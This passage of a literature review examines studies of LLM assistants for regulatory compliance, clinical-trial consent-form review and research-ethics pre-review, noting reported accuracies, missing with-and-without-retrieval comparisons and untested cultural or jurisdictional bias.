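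Removing the residents' complaints changed almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the model gave the complaints little weight because the permits don't regulate them. But only ten of the 74 incidents had a matching complaint, so leaving them out removed little information. The researchers found no public record of which incidents inspectors had thought worth investigating and didn't consult the environmental service. An AI grader scored the reports, so the study can't show whether any recommendation was right.

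### Consent forms and research-ethics review

Research ethics provides a closer parallel to checking a project against a code of ethics. Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, built an assistant for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. It reads clinical trial consent forms and reports how the company may reuse participants' data. The user uploads a form, and software retrieves up to ten passages for each of 21 questions, such as whether outside researchers may receive the data. GPT-4.1 then answers, quotes the supporting text and gives its reasoning. For most questions, it is prompted to answer "not applicable" if the form doesn't address the question, so it should not treat silence as consent.

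The forms came from several countries and in several languages. The software processes each form separately and clears its memory before the next, so it can't mix up two countries' versions as the Dutch system mixed up two plants. Measured against experts' answers, its accuracy was 81.6% on the first 438 forms and, after three rounds of changes to the prompts, 92.1% on 104 forms the researchers had held back. These figures pool all the forms, so the system could still do worse in some languages than in others.

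The assistant reports what a form permits but does not assess whether the permission is ethical. Other studies also test parts of a review. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract details such as risks and benefits from Japanese research documents. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, three models checked information sheets from six clinical trials against the standards of Britain's Health Research Authority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate and found the most departures from the guidance. None of these tasks requires a model to decide between competing values, where cultural bias would matter most.

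### What the evaluations leave out

To show that documents improve an assessment, researchers have to run the same model with and without them. They also need to involve people from more than one country to find out whether the assistant serves them equally well.

| System | Same model tested without the documents? | Participants from more than one culture or jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|
| *AIReg-Bench* | Yes, for GPT-4o | Six legal annotators, countries not given |
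| TAI Scan tool | No | No outside users |
| Canadian and Quebec agent | No, although it has a setting for this | No outside users |
| Dutch permit prototype | No, the permit conditions stayed in every prompt | No outside users |
| Consent-form assistant | No | Forms from several countries, checked by experts |

The missing comparison matters less for the consent forms than for public laws such as the AI Act, because a model may be able to answer questions about public laws from its training data but can't do so for confidential documents. A more useful test for the consent forms would put the whole form in the prompt, to see whether searching for passages loses anything.

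Testing the same model with and without supplied documents is practical. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* tested each base model on questions from a German guideline on mouth cancer, with and without access to the guideline. An automated judge scored the answers with no indication of which ones had been written with the guideline.

Without such a test, retrieval can get credit for other improvements. *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant* (Lovin, 2025) describes an assistant for questions about international sustainability reporting standards. The version with retrieval answered 72.2% of the questions that spanned several industries, 19.2 percentage points more than the baseline. But it also had a fine-tuned model and a step that identified the industry, and either could have produced part of the gain.

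None of the four compliance studies measured cultural or jurisdictional bias. *AIReg-Bench* reports "bias", but the term there means the average lean towards finding a system compliant. Marino and colleagues could run a matched test on the same excerpts by changing only the country of the company that made the system. If the ratings changed, they could check whether supplying the text of the Act reduced the difference.

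Most of the developers don't claim that retrieval reduces cultural bias. Davvetas and colleagues expect it to reduce false statements, and Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault want to tie each judgement to a source. Jurkevicius and Hsu do discuss unequal treatment. They cite American research in which the design of a screening programme shifted enforcement between communities, and warn that complaints partly reflect who tends to report. They didn't test whether their own system favoured some neighbourhoods.

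Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, come closest to claiming that local documents correct a general model's bias. They propose an assistant for the committees that approve research on people, but worry that general models have biases and blind spots and may not account for local culture and institutions. They argue that training the model on a committee's past discussions and decisions, its policies and local regulations, or giving it access to them, would ease most of these concerns. They haven't built or tested the system, and they call for pilot studies.

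They cite studies in which different committees interpreted the same rules differently and gave similar projects very different levels of scrutiny. An assistant that retrieves a committee's past decisions could make that committee more consistent with itself, but would also repeat its habits. If the committee had routinely asked more of studies in one community than in another, the assistant would retrieve those unequal demands as precedent.
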